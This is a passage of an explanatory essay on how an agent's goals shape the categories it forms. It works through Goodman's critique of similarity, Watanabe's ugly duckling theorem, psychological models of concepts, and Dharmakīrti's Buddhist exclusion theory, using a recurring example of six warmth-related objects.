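# Goal-dependent concept formation: how an agent's interests shape the categories it forms

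## What it means for a goal to shape a concept

Concept formation is goal-dependent when the concepts an agent forms depend on what it wants. People group things as food, as furniture or as dangerous, and each grouping lets them apply what they learned from one thing to the next. Philosophers, including Buddhists and pragmatists, debated where these groupings come from long before psychologists ran experiments on the question. Things in the world may already come in clusters that a mind only has to notice. Or the groupings may depend partly on an agent's interests, so that a creature with other wants would have sorted the same things differently. The question has recently come up in the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent learns from reward what to do. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) suggests that agents form a concept such as "fire"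 because they want to be warm.

The table shows which of six objects serve each of three goals. The objects are a campfire, a wool blanket, a freshly filled hot-water bottle, a sleeping dog, an electric torch and an empty plastic bottle.

| | Getting warm | Seeing in the dark | Carrying water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campfire | yes | yes | no |
| Wool blanket | yes | no | no |
| Hot-water bottle | yes | no | yes |
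| Sleeping dog | yes | no | no |
| Torch | no | yes | no |
| Empty plastic bottle | no | no | yes |

Someone who is cold would group the campfire with the blanket and the dog, while someone who has dropped their keys at night would group it with the torch. The blanket and the dog have the same answer in every column, so an agent with only these three goals would have no reason to tell them apart. This may be a satisfying result, or it may be a sign that the account leaves something out.

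A person's goal only partly determines which objects belong in a category. Whether an object serves the goal also depends on its properties and on the circumstances. A torch will not warm anyone, however cold they are, but if a cold person has a kettle, the plastic bottle can serve as a hot-water bottle, though not very well.

### Terms

A category is a set of things that someone treats as the same for some purpose. A concept is the mental representation an agent uses to recognise a category's members and reason about them. In Noba's *Categories and Concepts* (2025), a textbook chapter, the psychologist Gregory Murphy illustrates the difference with trucks. The category is the set of trucks in the world, and the concept is a person's mental representation of them, which can be wrong. Categories are easy to form. Murphy's example is the dust, papers, monitor, pens, cup and orange that happen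 to be on one desk. People can infer almost nothing else about an object from knowing that it belongs to this category, but they can infer a good deal from knowing that something is a truck.

Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho point out in *Categorization and Concepts* that people who put two objects in the same category do not treat them alike for all purposes. For example, a person who categorizes both a dog and a campfire as sources of warmth will curl up against the dog but not the fire.

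The word "concept" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) distinguishes the representation itself from the information a person stores with it. Someone thinking about hunting birds draws on different information from someone thinking about keeping them as pets, but both may be using the same concept of a bird. So a goal can change what comes to mind about birds without changing the concept of a bird.

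Each column of the table is a partition, which divides a set into groups so that each item falls in exactly one. (There are 31 ways to split six objects into two groups; the table shows three.) Everyday categories rarely have such clear boundaries. Murphy cites an experiment in which McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked people membership questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and repeated the questions two weeks later. On borderline items, people changed their answers up to 22 percent of the time. People also judge some clear members to be better examples of their category than others, which psychologists call typicality. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

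Bird is a taxonomic category, an everyday kind whose members share many correlated features. An animal with feathers, for example, probably also flies and builds a nest. A goal-derived category, such as things useful for warmth, groups things because they serve a goal, and it usually cuts across such correlations. When people make one up on the spot, it is called an ad hoc category, a term from *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983). One example in the paper is things to take from one's home during a fire, which include children, a stereo, a dog and a blanket.

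### Two models of a concept

On the prototype model, a person who learns a category stores a summary of the features its members tend to have, weighted by how common each feature is. For birds, having wings has a high weight, eating worms a lower one, and living in Antarctica a very low one. The person classifies a new thing by how well it matches the summary. For features that vary by degree, the summary can be an average, so four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches yield a prototype with a 4-inch tail. Goldstone and colleagues describe the classic experiment, by Posner and Keele (1968). Posner and Keele made distorted copies of nine-dot patterns by shifting the dots at random, then trained people to sort the copies without showing them the originals. Afterwards people sorted the unseen originals better than they sorted new distortions, as though they had extracted the average.

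In the exemplar model, a person remembers particular examples instead of a summary. They compare a new thing with each example, add up the similarities for each category and pick the category with the highest total. Murphy cites Allen and Brooks (1991), who taught people a rule for sorting richly detailed items, then showed them new items that closely resembled an old one but belonged to the other category under the rule. People often went by the resemblance and chose the wrong category. The exemplar model has done better in most direct comparisons, though mainly in experiments where people see a few items repeatedly, and many researchers now think that people use both summaries and remembered examples.

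Neither model explains where the relevant features come from. Lupyan (2026) notes in *Categorization* that both have tended to assume the learner already has them. For the six objects, finding those features is most of the problem. Averaging a campfire, a blanket, a hot-water bottle and a dog produces nothing anyone would use to keep warm. Remembering the four separately helps little, since a stone still hot from the sun resembles none of them until one counts warmth as a feature and gives it more weight than the rest. In either model, goals could set these weights, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

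### Three answers and four claims

Researchers give three competing accounts of what holds a category together. On the similarity account, things belong together because they share features, regardless of who is classifying them. On the function account, they belong together because of what they do or were made to do. On the goal account, they belong together because treating them alike serves a goal of the agent classifying them.

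The hot-water bottle can be grouped in different ways. Its shape is closest to the plastic bottle's. Its makers meant it to warm beds, which puts it with the blanket. But a walker whose flask leaks may want it for carrying drinking water. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell (2017) observe in *Category learning with a goal* that most psychologists take some middle position. They also criticize the usual experiment, which gives people items with easily separable features and one correct way to sort them. This design assumes that the structure already exists in the world, so it can hardly test whether it does.

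"Goals shape concepts" can itself mean several things. Four versions, from weak to strong:

1. The selection claim: goals select which of a person's existing categories they use at the moment.
2. The learning claim: goals decide which categories a person learns and keeps.
3. The boundary claim: goals fix where a category's boundary runs and which members are its best examples.
4. The goals-only claim: apart from goals there is no grouping at all.

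The selection claim is modest and seems hard to deny. Someone who knows that the dog is a mammal, a pet and a warm body can use whichever category suits their current purpose. To support the claim, an experimenter has to change people's task while their knowledge stays the same, and see whether they sort or perceive things differently. Lupyan reviews results of this kind for colour. When a task encourages people to think in colour categories, they distinguish a blue from a green more easily than two blues that differ by the same amount. When the task has them distinguish shades of blue, or choose from a continuous range of colours, that advantage shrinks or disappears. These results don't suggest that anyone's concept of blue has changed.

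The learning claim requires a lasting difference. To test it, an experimenter would give two groups the same items but different goals, then remove the goals and ask both groups the same questions. If the groups still sort the items differently, the goals affected what they learned. Both groups need the same items because, in ordinary life, goals also change what people come across. Birdwatchers have more bird categories than other people partly because they have seen more birds, and that alone might explain the extra categories.

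The learning claim is compatible with a world full of ready-made groupings, where goals only determine which ones a person learns. The boundary claim is harder to reconcile with that picture. It needs evidence that judgements of membership or typicality depend on how well a thing serves the goal, beyond the effects of how much it resembles the other members and how often people meet it. This is expected for things useful for warmth, because the goal defines the category, so a category like bird or tree is a harder test. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, reviewed signs that serving a goal matters to typicality in taxonomic categories like these too, and found it difficult to say whether taxonomic and goal-derived categories differ fundamentally.

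No experiment could prove the goals-only claim outright, because it denies that grouping without a goal exists anywhere, but a single sound case would refute it. Medin and colleagues describe experiments in which babies of three to four months looked at cats until they lost interest. A dog or a tiger then revived their attention, but a new cat did not. It is hard to name a goal that the category of cats served for them, though noticing a difference may not amount to having a concept. It would also count against the claim if agents who want different things formed the same categories. Murphy notes that very different cultures share categories such as chairs, dogs, parties and jars, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people everywhere also share many wants.

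The second half of the goals-only claim is about the world, not minds. Even if every mind groups things for a purpose, there might still be natural kinds, which are groupings said to reflect the structure of the world and not only the classifier's interests. Assessing this half of the claim relies heavily on philosophical argument.

### Momentary, standing and evolved goals

A goal is what an agent wants to bring about. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell use the narrower notion of a task goal, a state the agent wants but has not yet reached in a particular situation, such as having sugar in one's coffee. Such momentary goals are the easiest to study because an experimenter can assign them.

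Standing goals come with an occupation or a way of life. Momentary goals can also become standing ones. A person packing for a first trip has to work out what to take, while a weekly traveller already has the category in memory. Barsalou's 2026 entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science extends the point to the word "food", which groups apples, salmon and bread across plants, animals and artefacts because people eat them. Occupation can also be reflected in how people form categories. In a study that Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell cite, tree experts who did research and teaching grouped trees much as botanical classification does, while landscapers made groups such as shade trees and weed trees. But people are not randomly assigned to professions, and landscapers and botanists differ in training and knowledge as well as in goals. This kind of comparison therefore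 cannot separate the effect of goals from the effects of training and knowledge.

Evolved goals are goals only in an extended sense. Lupyan mentions the "bug detectors" of some insect-hunting frogs, cells that respond selectively to small, dark, moving objects. The frog need not want anything in the way a cold person wants heat. The cells presumably evolved because frogs that had them ate better and left more offspring. An experimenter cannot give a frog a different ancestry, so evidence that evolved goals shape categories has to come largely from comparing species.

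If every influence on a concept counts as a goal, the goals-only claim is trivially true. The definition of a category given above includes the phrase "for some purpose", and reading that as "for some goal" would also settle the dispute by definition. A goal explains a category only if one can name the goal without mentioning the category, and if a different goal would have led to a different category, given the same things and the same knowledge. Wanting to be warm meets both conditions, since an agent that wanted to see in the dark instead would leave the dog out of its category.

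Some current theories meet the condition only in part. Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, argue that the brain categorises signals from the start of processing, to serve the goals of the situation and to meet the body's energy needs before they arise. Orenstein (2026), in *Rethinking how our brains use categories to make sense of the world*, explains that on this view the category "dog" arises from a person's needs and a set of learned actions, such as running away or petting. This is a substantive claim about goals, since it implies that someone who fears dogs and someone who likes them ought to categorise them differently. But nearly any useful category helps an animal save energy, so saving energy cannot explain why the animal formed one category rather than another unless we can also say which alternatives would have used more energy.

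Prediction raises the same difficulty. Goldstone and colleagues mention the possibility that people create all concepts to meet a need for inference, and that "bird" comes to mind automatically only because people have used it so often. This may well be right, but if wanting to predict things is a goal like any other, then every category that tracks real similarities is goal-derived. The similarity answer would then no longer be a distinct alternative, even though no one has refuted it.

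Context can also alter a concept without any goal doing so. People judge grey hair to be more like white hair than black, but grey clouds to be more like black clouds than white. In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) even suggest that people construct all their concepts afresh on each use and that the apparent stability of concepts is an illusion. Barsalou, in an encyclopedia entry, objects to calling all of this "ad hoc". Grouping a dog with a blanket when facing a fire is different from never thinking of birds in quite the same way twice, and only the fire case, as it stands, is evidence about goals.

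## Why similarity alone does not fix a category

On the similarity account, a blanket and a dog belong in the same category if they share enough features. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that sharing features means very little until someone says which features count. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he tries several definitions of similarity and rejects each one.

If sharing one property makes two things similar, then everything is similar to everything else. A dog and a torch, for example, both weigh less than a piano, and neither existed in 1800. If similar things have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. On Goodman's view, counting shared properties can't show that the dog is more like a blanket than like the torch either. He treats a property as the class of things that have it, and any collection of things makes a class, so every pair of things shares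 the same number of properties. The last option is to count only the important properties, but Goodman thinks importance varies "with every shift of context and interest".

Once we name the property that two things share, calling them "similar" adds no information. Saying that a dog and a blanket are similar in being warm means only that both are warm.

Even if we agree on which properties are relevant, similarity between pairs may not yield a category. Goodman imagines three discs. One is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three.

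Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept much of this but think Goodman leaves something out. People usually combine many properties into one judgement of similarity, and how they do so also needs explaining. There is evidence that they multiply matches and mismatches rather than add them. Leaving the properties unnamed can also be useful. Someone who sees an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake does well to keep away, because the two may share properties nobody has checked. This is a good defence of similarity as a guide to action, but it holds only if the person compares the right features, such as the snake's appearance rather than the sound of its name.

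### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved a more general version of Goodman's claim about numbers. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof and its assumptions.

The theorem applies to n objects that can all be told apart. Each predicate is identified with the set of objects it is true of, and every such set counts, including the set of all n objects and the empty set. The theorem states that for any two different objects, exactly 2^(n−2) predicates are true of both.

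We can prove this for the six objects in the earlier table by defining each predicate by the objects it is true of. Each object is either in or out, so there are 2^6 = 64 predicates. If the dog and the blanket are both in, four objects are left to decide, so 2^4 = 16 predicates are true of both. Likewise, 16 are true of neither, 16 of only the dog and 16 of only the blanket. The two objects therefore agree on 32 predicates and disagree on 32. These counts don't depend on what the objects are like, so they are the same for the dog and the torch. With n objects, fixing two leaves n−2 to decide, so 2^(n−2) predicates are true of both. Goodman's total is 2^n − 1 rather than 2^n because he leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing.

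Blumson measures resemblance as the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Any two objects share 16 properties, and each has 16 that the other lacks, so their resemblance is always 16/(16 + 16 + 16), or one third.

It may look like cheating to count predicates such as "is the dog, the torch or the plastic bottle". But the same result follows if one starts from ordinary features and combines them with "and", "or" and "not", as the pattern-recognition blog 37steps explains. The table had three yes-or-no columns: warmth, light and carrying water. Three such features allow 8 descriptions and 2^8 = 256 ways of combining the features into a new one. The campfire and the blanket differ in one column, while the torch and the hot-water bottle differ in all three. Yet each pair agrees on exactly 128 of the 256. The original columns are still among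 them, but so are combinations like "gives warmth or carries water, but not both", and over the whole list the differences cancel out. (The blanket and the dog have identical rows, so they agree on all 256. The theorem covers only objects that the features can tell apart.)

Which features are simple and which are combinations depends on the language, so counting only the simple ones does not solve the problem. Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. This definition is clumsy in English, but in a language with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" would need an equally clumsy one. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

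Blumson considers whether the problem arises because there are infinitely many predicates. In that case, the proof must also assume that any infinite list of predicates can be joined by "or" or by "and" into a further predicate, and that "and" and "or" combine over infinite lists as they do over finite ones. The first assumption is open to doubt because nobody can utter an infinitely long phrase, but Blumson answers that a short phrase will often do, as "is an odd number of years old" does for infinitely many ages. Rejecting these assumptions would not help much anyway. The argument already works for six objects, and in the infinite case the fraction is undefined, so it cannot support the claim that the dog is more like the blanket than the torch.

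### Unequal weights

The theorem makes all pairs equally similar only if every predicate counts equally. Suppose each predicate has a weight, and the similarity of two objects is the total weight of the predicates true of both. If all 64 weights are 1, every pair has a similarity of 16. The table shows the similarity of three pairs when one predicate's weight rises from 1 to 11.

| Predicate with weight 11 | Campfire and blanket | Campfire and torch | Hot-water bottle and plastic bottle |
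|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Keeps a person warm | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| Gives light | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| Is bottle-shaped | 16 | 16 | 26 |

Unequal weights give pairs of objects different similarity scores only if they favour some sets of objects over others of the same size. If a predicate's weight depends only on how many objects it is true of, every pair still gets the same score, even when predicates true of only a few objects get more weight.

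But weights can produce any pattern of similarity. The six objects form 15 pairs, and for each pair there is a predicate true of those two and nothing else, so one could set each pair's score separately by weighting its predicate. The claim that people weight features therefore predicts nothing by itself. A theory must also explain where the weights come from, without relying on the categories it is meant to explain.

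The last row of the table adds a further complication because "is bottle-shaped" and "can carry water" are true of the same two of these six objects, which makes them a single predicate in the theorem. Someone who wants to carry water and someone who only looks at shapes would therefore raise the same weight.

### An inborn sense of similarity

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. O. Quine answered that people are born with some of the weights. In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that no creature could form a habit without some such prior ordering. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) quotes another version of the argument, in which a learner without degrees of similarity would extend each rewarded response equally to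 every future situation.

This seems right, and it limits how much learning can explain. A learner couldn't acquire all its weights from experience, because it would need some already to generalise from the first experience to the second. The argument doesn't show which weights are inborn, or how many.

Quine thought that natural selection presumably explains our innate sense of similarity, insofar as that sense fits the regularities of nature and makes simple predictions succeed (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). He also thought that other standards of similarity take over as people mature, and above all as they do science. For example, he called colour "king in our innate quality space" but "undistinguished in cosmic circles" (quoted in *Simple Colours*, 2009).

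Medin and colleagues doubt that a fixed perceptual similarity could explain everything psychologists use it to explain. Even with purely visual displays, people notice abstract relations, for example that the left shape in both displays is larger and darker than the right one. Children's judgements also change as they grow up. When told that a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically explains that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and release it later.

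So inborn weights can get learning started, but they don't explain the adult's answer. They also don't support much of a role for momentary goals, because a weight fixed at birth is the same whether the animal is cold or thirsty. At most, it reflects an evolved goal, in the extended sense of "goal".

### A short list of real properties

Some philosophers think the world determines the weights. They hold that only a few predicates correspond to real properties, and that "is the dog or the torch" does not. On this view, the predicates that correspond to real properties get a weight of 1, and all others get 0.

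It is difficult to decide which properties belong on the list. David Lewis's best-known candidates come from physics and include charge and mass. Blumson objects that everyday objects don't typically resemble each other in these respects. If a dog reminds someone of a blanket, for example, its charge is not the reason. If the list includes every predicate that is true of at least one thing, it is far too long, and any two different things still come out one-third alike. If it includes only the most specific predicates, each true only of things with the same complete description, then things whose descriptions differ at all share nothing.

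David Armstrong's list falls in between. He excludes properties formed with "not" or "or", but he holds that if something has two real properties, having both is also a real property. Blumson draws on a 1986 proof by John Bacon that these rules make all of a thing's real properties identical. Suppose the dog has two real properties, being warm and being furry, so that being warm and furry is also a real property. Being warm is logically equivalent to "being warm, or being warm and furry". That joins two real properties with "or", which Armstrong forbids unless the two are the same property. So being warm is the same property as being warm and furry. By the same reasoning, so is being furry, and therefore being warm is the same property as being furry. It follows that nothing can have more than one real property, and the resemblance between any two different things is zero.

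Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give them graded weights, though he does not claim to have ruled out every possible list. He leaves open whether the weights measure how natural a property is, as Lewis thought, or how important it is to someone, as Goodman thought. He proposes some formal rules for the weights. The more specific of two predicates should count at least as much as the less specific one, so "red" should count at least as much as "red or green". His first version borrows rules from probability that are too rigid. If red matches yellow in weight and orange matches purple, then "red or orange" would have to count exactly as much as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look more alike than yellow and purple things do. A looser rule avoids this, but infinite totals remain a problem. A two-kilogram object and a three-kilogram object share infinitely many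 properties of the form "weighs between one and r kilograms". If each property's weight is above a fixed positive minimum, the total is infinite.

Even without that problem, the rules would not determine the weights. They allow all six objects to be treated alike. A predicate's weight then depends only on how many objects it is true of, so every pair is again equally similar.

### Correlated features and background theories

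The psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave the similarity account its most influential defence in the 1970s. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), she argued that certain features in the world tend to occur together. Wings, for example, occur with feathers much more often than with fur, so a category like "bird" captures a real cluster of features.

Correlations of this kind strongly constrain categories, because wanting something does not change them. Wings go with feathers for hunters and birdwatchers alike. But a person needs a list of features before looking for correlations among them. If the list includes every predicate, the correlations do not single out any group of objects. For example, 20 predicates are true of exactly three of the six objects, and each of these overlaps with the other predicates in the same pattern. Wings and feathers stand out as a bundle only because nobody lists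 predicates like "has feathers or is a torch".

Rosch recognized part of this. She stressed that she meant the world as someone perceives it, and that a person's needs partly determine which attributes they perceive. She also noticed that some attributes people listed, such as having a seat, make sense only to someone who already knows what a chair is.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people's knowledge of the world determines which features matter. In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. Other people may conclude that the guest is drunk because the behaviour fits their rough theory of what alcohol does, though they are unlikely to have stored "jumps into pools in clothes" as a feature of drunk people. Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity is "at least as much a consequence as a cause" of what holds a concept together (quoted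 by Medin and colleagues).

Experiments support this. Medin and colleagues cite a study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) in which novices and experts classified physics problems. The novices mostly went by surface features and the experts by underlying principles. Both groups had the same task, so it is hard to attribute the difference to their immediate goals, though the experts had presumably spent years solving such problems for a purpose. Another study found a similar effect of knowledge in infants aged 10 to 12 months. Those with no specific knowledge of containers generalised from one cup to another by overall similarity, but those who had experienced how a bottom helps a cup hold things generalised by whether a cup had a bottom.

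A theory can explain why the weights change, but it explains the initial weights less well. The party guests' theory already contains the concepts of alcohol, clothes and strange behaviour. If each of those concepts needed a theory to select its features, it would be hard to see how anyone could form a first concept, and Quine's argument for some inborn weights would apply again.

### The act of comparison

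Medin and colleagues propose that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people compare them. Their clearest evidence from earlier work comes from Amos Tversky, who asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. The study took place during the Cold War, and Poland probably made people think of the division between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list, geography became the natural way to divide the countries, which put Austria with neighbouring Hungary.

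Medin and colleagues tested whether comparing a picture with another can change the features people see in it. They showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked them to list what the two had in common and how they differed. In 17 of the 21 sets, one drawing was ambiguous. One such drawing could be seen as having three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump on the right counted as a prong. Some students saw it beside a shape with three clear prongs, others beside a shape with four. On average, students interpreted the ambiguous drawing in line with its partner in 15.75 descriptions per set, and the other way in 4.86. In the other four sets, which had no ambiguous drawing, students more often mentioned the features that set the two drawings apart.

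These results are a problem for the view that goals set all the weights. Tversky's participants all had the same task, and so did the students, but changing a neighbouring item changed which features mattered. Still, comparison is only part of the explanation. The people judging Austria already knew about its politics and location, and the list of countries only affected which of these they used. Outside a laboratory, a person also usually needs some reason to compare a dog with a blanket, such as being cold.

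### Goals

Goodman's own examples mostly involve what people want. At an airport check-in, the pilot cares about the weight of the luggage, while passengers care about who owns each piece and where it is going. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but for a thirsty person the first and third belong together.

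The examples make it plausible that goals supply some weights, but they also show other influences. A thirsty person who doesn't know about the acid would probably still group the two colourless liquids, so thirst changes the grouping only when combined with that knowledge. In Goodman's airport example, a spectator notices the shape, size and colour of the bags. The spectator has no obvious use for these properties, but some bags presumably still look more alike than others. In a study by Barsalou, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when he mentioned pets than when he gave no context, though none of the participants needed a pet.

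The theorem therefore implies only that if some pairs of things are more alike than others, some predicates must count for more than others, and something has to select them. It doesn't imply that goals make the selection, and it could not, because "can carry water" and "is bottle-shaped" are the same predicate in the proof, though only one of them has anything to do with what a person wants. Inborn weights, correlations among features, theories and comparisons can all break the tie between pairs, and probably all do.

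*The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) draws a stronger conclusion, that cognitive concepts have to merge with decision-making guided by the values of the occasion. That may be true, but counting predicates is not enough to show it. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, reads Goodman more cautiously. He agrees that kinds are relevant for one purpose or another, but adds that facts about nature may make them relevant.

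Appealing to goals also raises a version of the problem it is meant to solve. Goodman points out that the command "Do that again" is unclear until we know what counts as the same action, which might be swatting another fly or repeating the exact movement. Wanting to be warm again is unclear in the same way. Being warm beside a fire and being warm under a blanket involve different sensations and risks, so a person who would be satisfied with either has already grouped them together.

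## Dharmakīrti's account: grouping different things by their effects

The Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who lived in the sixth or seventh century, faced an extreme form of the same problem. He held that only particular things are real, and that each is unique and lasts only a moment. On this view, two campfires have no property in common, and neither do two feelings of warmth. Yet people call both fires "fire", expect both to warm them, and are usually right. He argued that people group things by the effects that matter to them and ignore the remaining differences.

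### One word for many things

Dharmakīrti reworked a theory by Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher who lived from about 480 to 540. Their opponents in the Brahmanical schools explained general words by universals: one real thing, cowness, is present in every cow, and "cow" applies to whatever has it. Dharmakīrti thought this led to absurdities, "just one disaster after another" in the translation Tom Tillemans gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011). When a potter makes a new pot, potness has to get into it. But potness was not there before the pot existed, and it does not move there from an older pot. It also has no parts, so part of it cannot move to the new pot while the rest stays in the old one.

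Believers in universals can reply, as Tillemans notes, that a universal need not be in only one place at a time. Mc Allister (2011) translates a better argument in *Ratnakīrti's Apohasiddhi*. Cows differ from one another as well as from horses, so anyone who believes in cowness must explain why it attaches to cows and not to horses. Whatever explains that could also explain directly why people use one word for cows, so there would be no need to posit cowness.

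Dignāga's alternative was exclusion (apoha), the theory that a word applies to a thing by ruling out others. In an example from *Apoha* (Prueitt 2023), "oak" rules out maples but not trees. People have met things rightly called both "oak" and "tree", but never one rightly called both "oak" and "maple". Likewise, blue things are those that are not non-blue. Nobody supposes that a banana and a fire engine share a property of non-blueness, and on this theory blue things need not share a property of blueness either.

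Two negations normally cancel out, so Dharmakīrti needs an argument for using them here. He starts from the claim that a real thing has no parts. If a word captured the thing as it is, it would capture all of it, so a second word would add nothing and all the words for that thing would be synonyms. But a second word does add something, because for Dharmakīrti each word removes a different mistake. For example, someone who mistakes a piece of mother-of-pearl for silver has already seen what is there. Learning that it is not silver removes that mistake, but they may still be making others.

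Exclusion alone, though, does not determine which things belong in the same category. A campfire differs from infinitely many other things, so infinitely many exclusions are true of it, as Prueitt explains. (Goodman later found the same problem with shared properties.) Something has to select among these exclusions, and for Dharmakīrti it is the habits, bodies and goals of living beings.

### From a perceived thing to the judgement "the same"

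In *What's in a Concept?*, Thompson (2023) describes Dharmakīrti's mechanism in terms borrowed from cognitive science. His example is seeing a patch of blue, but the same steps apply when a cold person sees a campfire.

1. A particular fire affects the person's eyes.
2. It causes an image in the mind. The image is as unique as the fire, and no concept is involved yet.
3. The image activates an imprint (vāsanā), a trace of earlier experience with fires, and the person expects warmth.
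4. Because warmth interests them, they ignore the ways in which this image differs from earlier ones, and they exclude whatever lacks the expected effect.
5. They judge "this is fire", which treats the new thing as the same as the old ones.

The images that lead to this judgement share only their difference from images that do not activate the imprint. Thompson also mentions evidence that people can categorise objects within 13 to 18 milliseconds. That leaves little time for a stage of seeing without concepts, though it does not rule one out.

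None of the steps requires language. Dharmakīrti defines conceptual awareness as awareness whose content is fit to be associated with words. Chaturvedi explains in *Taking Non-Conceptualism Back to Dharmakīrti* that Dharmakīrti's commentators took this definition to cover creatures that have no words but can recognise things, so a dog can have a concept of food.

Prueitt adds a reason why any creature would form concepts. Desires come from past experience, so a creature that saw every fire as wholly new would have no reason to approach one.

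If two things count as the same because they have the same effect, the account needs an explanation of how effects can be the same. An objector in Mc Allister's translation points out that one pot's carrying water is a different event from another's, so the pots do not have the same effect. Dharmakīrti answers that the pots count as the same because they cause cognitions that count as the same, and that a cognition counts as the same because it is "the reason for the same judgement".

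According to Thompson, Dharmakīrti holds that two judgements need no further common effect to count as the same, because each presents its content as the same as before. Certain particulars, by their nature, cause such judgements in creatures with certain imprints.

Explanations have to stop somewhere, and it is reasonable to stop this one at a disposition to respond alike. But that disposition is not a goal. The goal depends on an existing grouping, as wanting to be warm again does.

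This account must also explain where the earliest imprints came from. Quine, who faced a similar question about our sense of similarity, appealed to natural selection. Dharmakīrti held that imprints have no beginning, since beings carry them over from earlier lives. *Carving out Conventional Worlds* (Prueitt 2016) describes how Utpaladeva and Abhinavagupta, two later philosophers from a school devoted to the god Śiva, adopted Dharmakīrti's account of concepts but rejected this part. They argued that imprints could not explain how an undivided consciousness gives rise to a world of separate subjects and objects. They were objecting to Dharmakīrti's final position, which denies that external objects exist. Tillemans finds it striking how little that position changes the rest of Dharmakīrti's philosophy, including his account of language.

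### The herbs, the corpse and the father

Dharmakīrti's best-known example is a set of plants that reduce fever. Each works in its own way, and nobody can point to a shared property that explains why they work. People with a fever want relief and do not care how they get it, so they ignore the differences between the plants and exclude everything that does not lower a fever. Thompson comments that anyone who thinks the plants must share some "antipyreticness" is projecting their own interest onto the plants.

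Things useful for warmth can also be grouped by their effect. A campfire gives off heat and a blanket keeps the body's own heat in, but either will warm someone who is cold. Thompson gives colour as an example from modern science. Many physically different mixtures of wavelengths count as blue because of how they affect a human observer.

The herbs are a persuasive but easy case, because an effect defines the category, as it does for things useful for warmth. Dharmakīrti makes the much broader claim that "tree" and "blue" work this way too. The herbs illustrate that claim by analogy but aren't evidence for it.

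Dharmakīrti uses the example of a corpse to show that one thing can fall under very different concepts. He says in a single sentence that the same visible form can prompt the concepts "corpse", "desirable woman" and "food". Prueitt expands this into a scene with an ascetic who has come to a graveyard to meditate on impermanence, a lustful visitor who desires the body, and a hungry dog. The ascetic and the lustful visitor both see a dead human being, so their concepts partly overlap. The dog ignores the fact that the body is human and the differences between it and the dead bird the dog ate yesterday, but not the difference between the body and the wood stacked for the funeral pyre. All three judge correctly, in the sense that the body can do what each expects of it.

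On Prueitt's account, Dharmakīrti concludes that being repulsive and being desirable are not real properties of the body, because a real thing cannot have contradictory properties, just as a fire cannot be both hot and cold. The example of the body seems to support only a weaker conclusion, that these categories depend on a relation between the thing and whoever perceives it. A body can be repulsive to one visitor and desirable to another without contradiction, just as a suitcase can be heavy for a child and light for an adult.

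The example also does not isolate the effect of goals. The ascetic, the lustful visitor and the dog want different things, but they also differ in training and past experience, and the dog is a different species. In his own sentence, as Prueitt translates it, Dharmakīrti mentions habituation, the acuity of the cognition and the context, but not goals. An ascetic would presumably still see a corpse after finishing the day's meditation, so the perception may come from training rather than from a current goal.

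In the same passage, Dharmakīrti describes someone who sees their father approaching and thinks "My father is coming", not that a teacher is coming, although the father is also their teacher. He attributes this to factors such as proximity and salience. Prueitt explains that a man is someone's father for life but may be their teacher only for a while and in certain settings, so "father" usually comes to mind first. This is a case of the selection claim, since the person has both concepts, both are correct, and they use one. But the selection is mostly habitual and need not involve a particular goal.

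### Useful errors

For Dharmakīrti, every concept is an error because it treats different things as the same. Prueitt gives the example of someone who wants milk, looks at a field of animals, and judges that they are all cows. There is no cowness in the field, so the judgement is strictly false. It can still guide the person to milk, provided that it matches what the animals can do.

This limits what an agent's goals can achieve. The grouping is mental, but the causal powers behind it are not up to the agent.

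According to Prueitt, acting on a concept involves two further errors. People believe that the concept is really present in the thing, which is why they walk towards the fire. They also believe that the fire they reach is the one they saw, but if things last only a moment, that fire has already gone and they reach one that it caused. Neither error does any harm as long as the later fire warms them. People find out whether a judgement was trustworthy by acting on it, for example by eating what they took to be food and being nourished.

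Tillemans argues that, for Dharmakīrti, practical success is how people justify a judgement, but it does not make the judgement true. For example, someone who thinks they have seen a vase can check whether it holds water. Their goal may explain why they check that and not the vase's colour, but it does not affect the result. On this account, a lucky guess that gets someone what they want is not knowledge, because a reliable cognition also has to come about in a reliable way.

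### The charge of circularity

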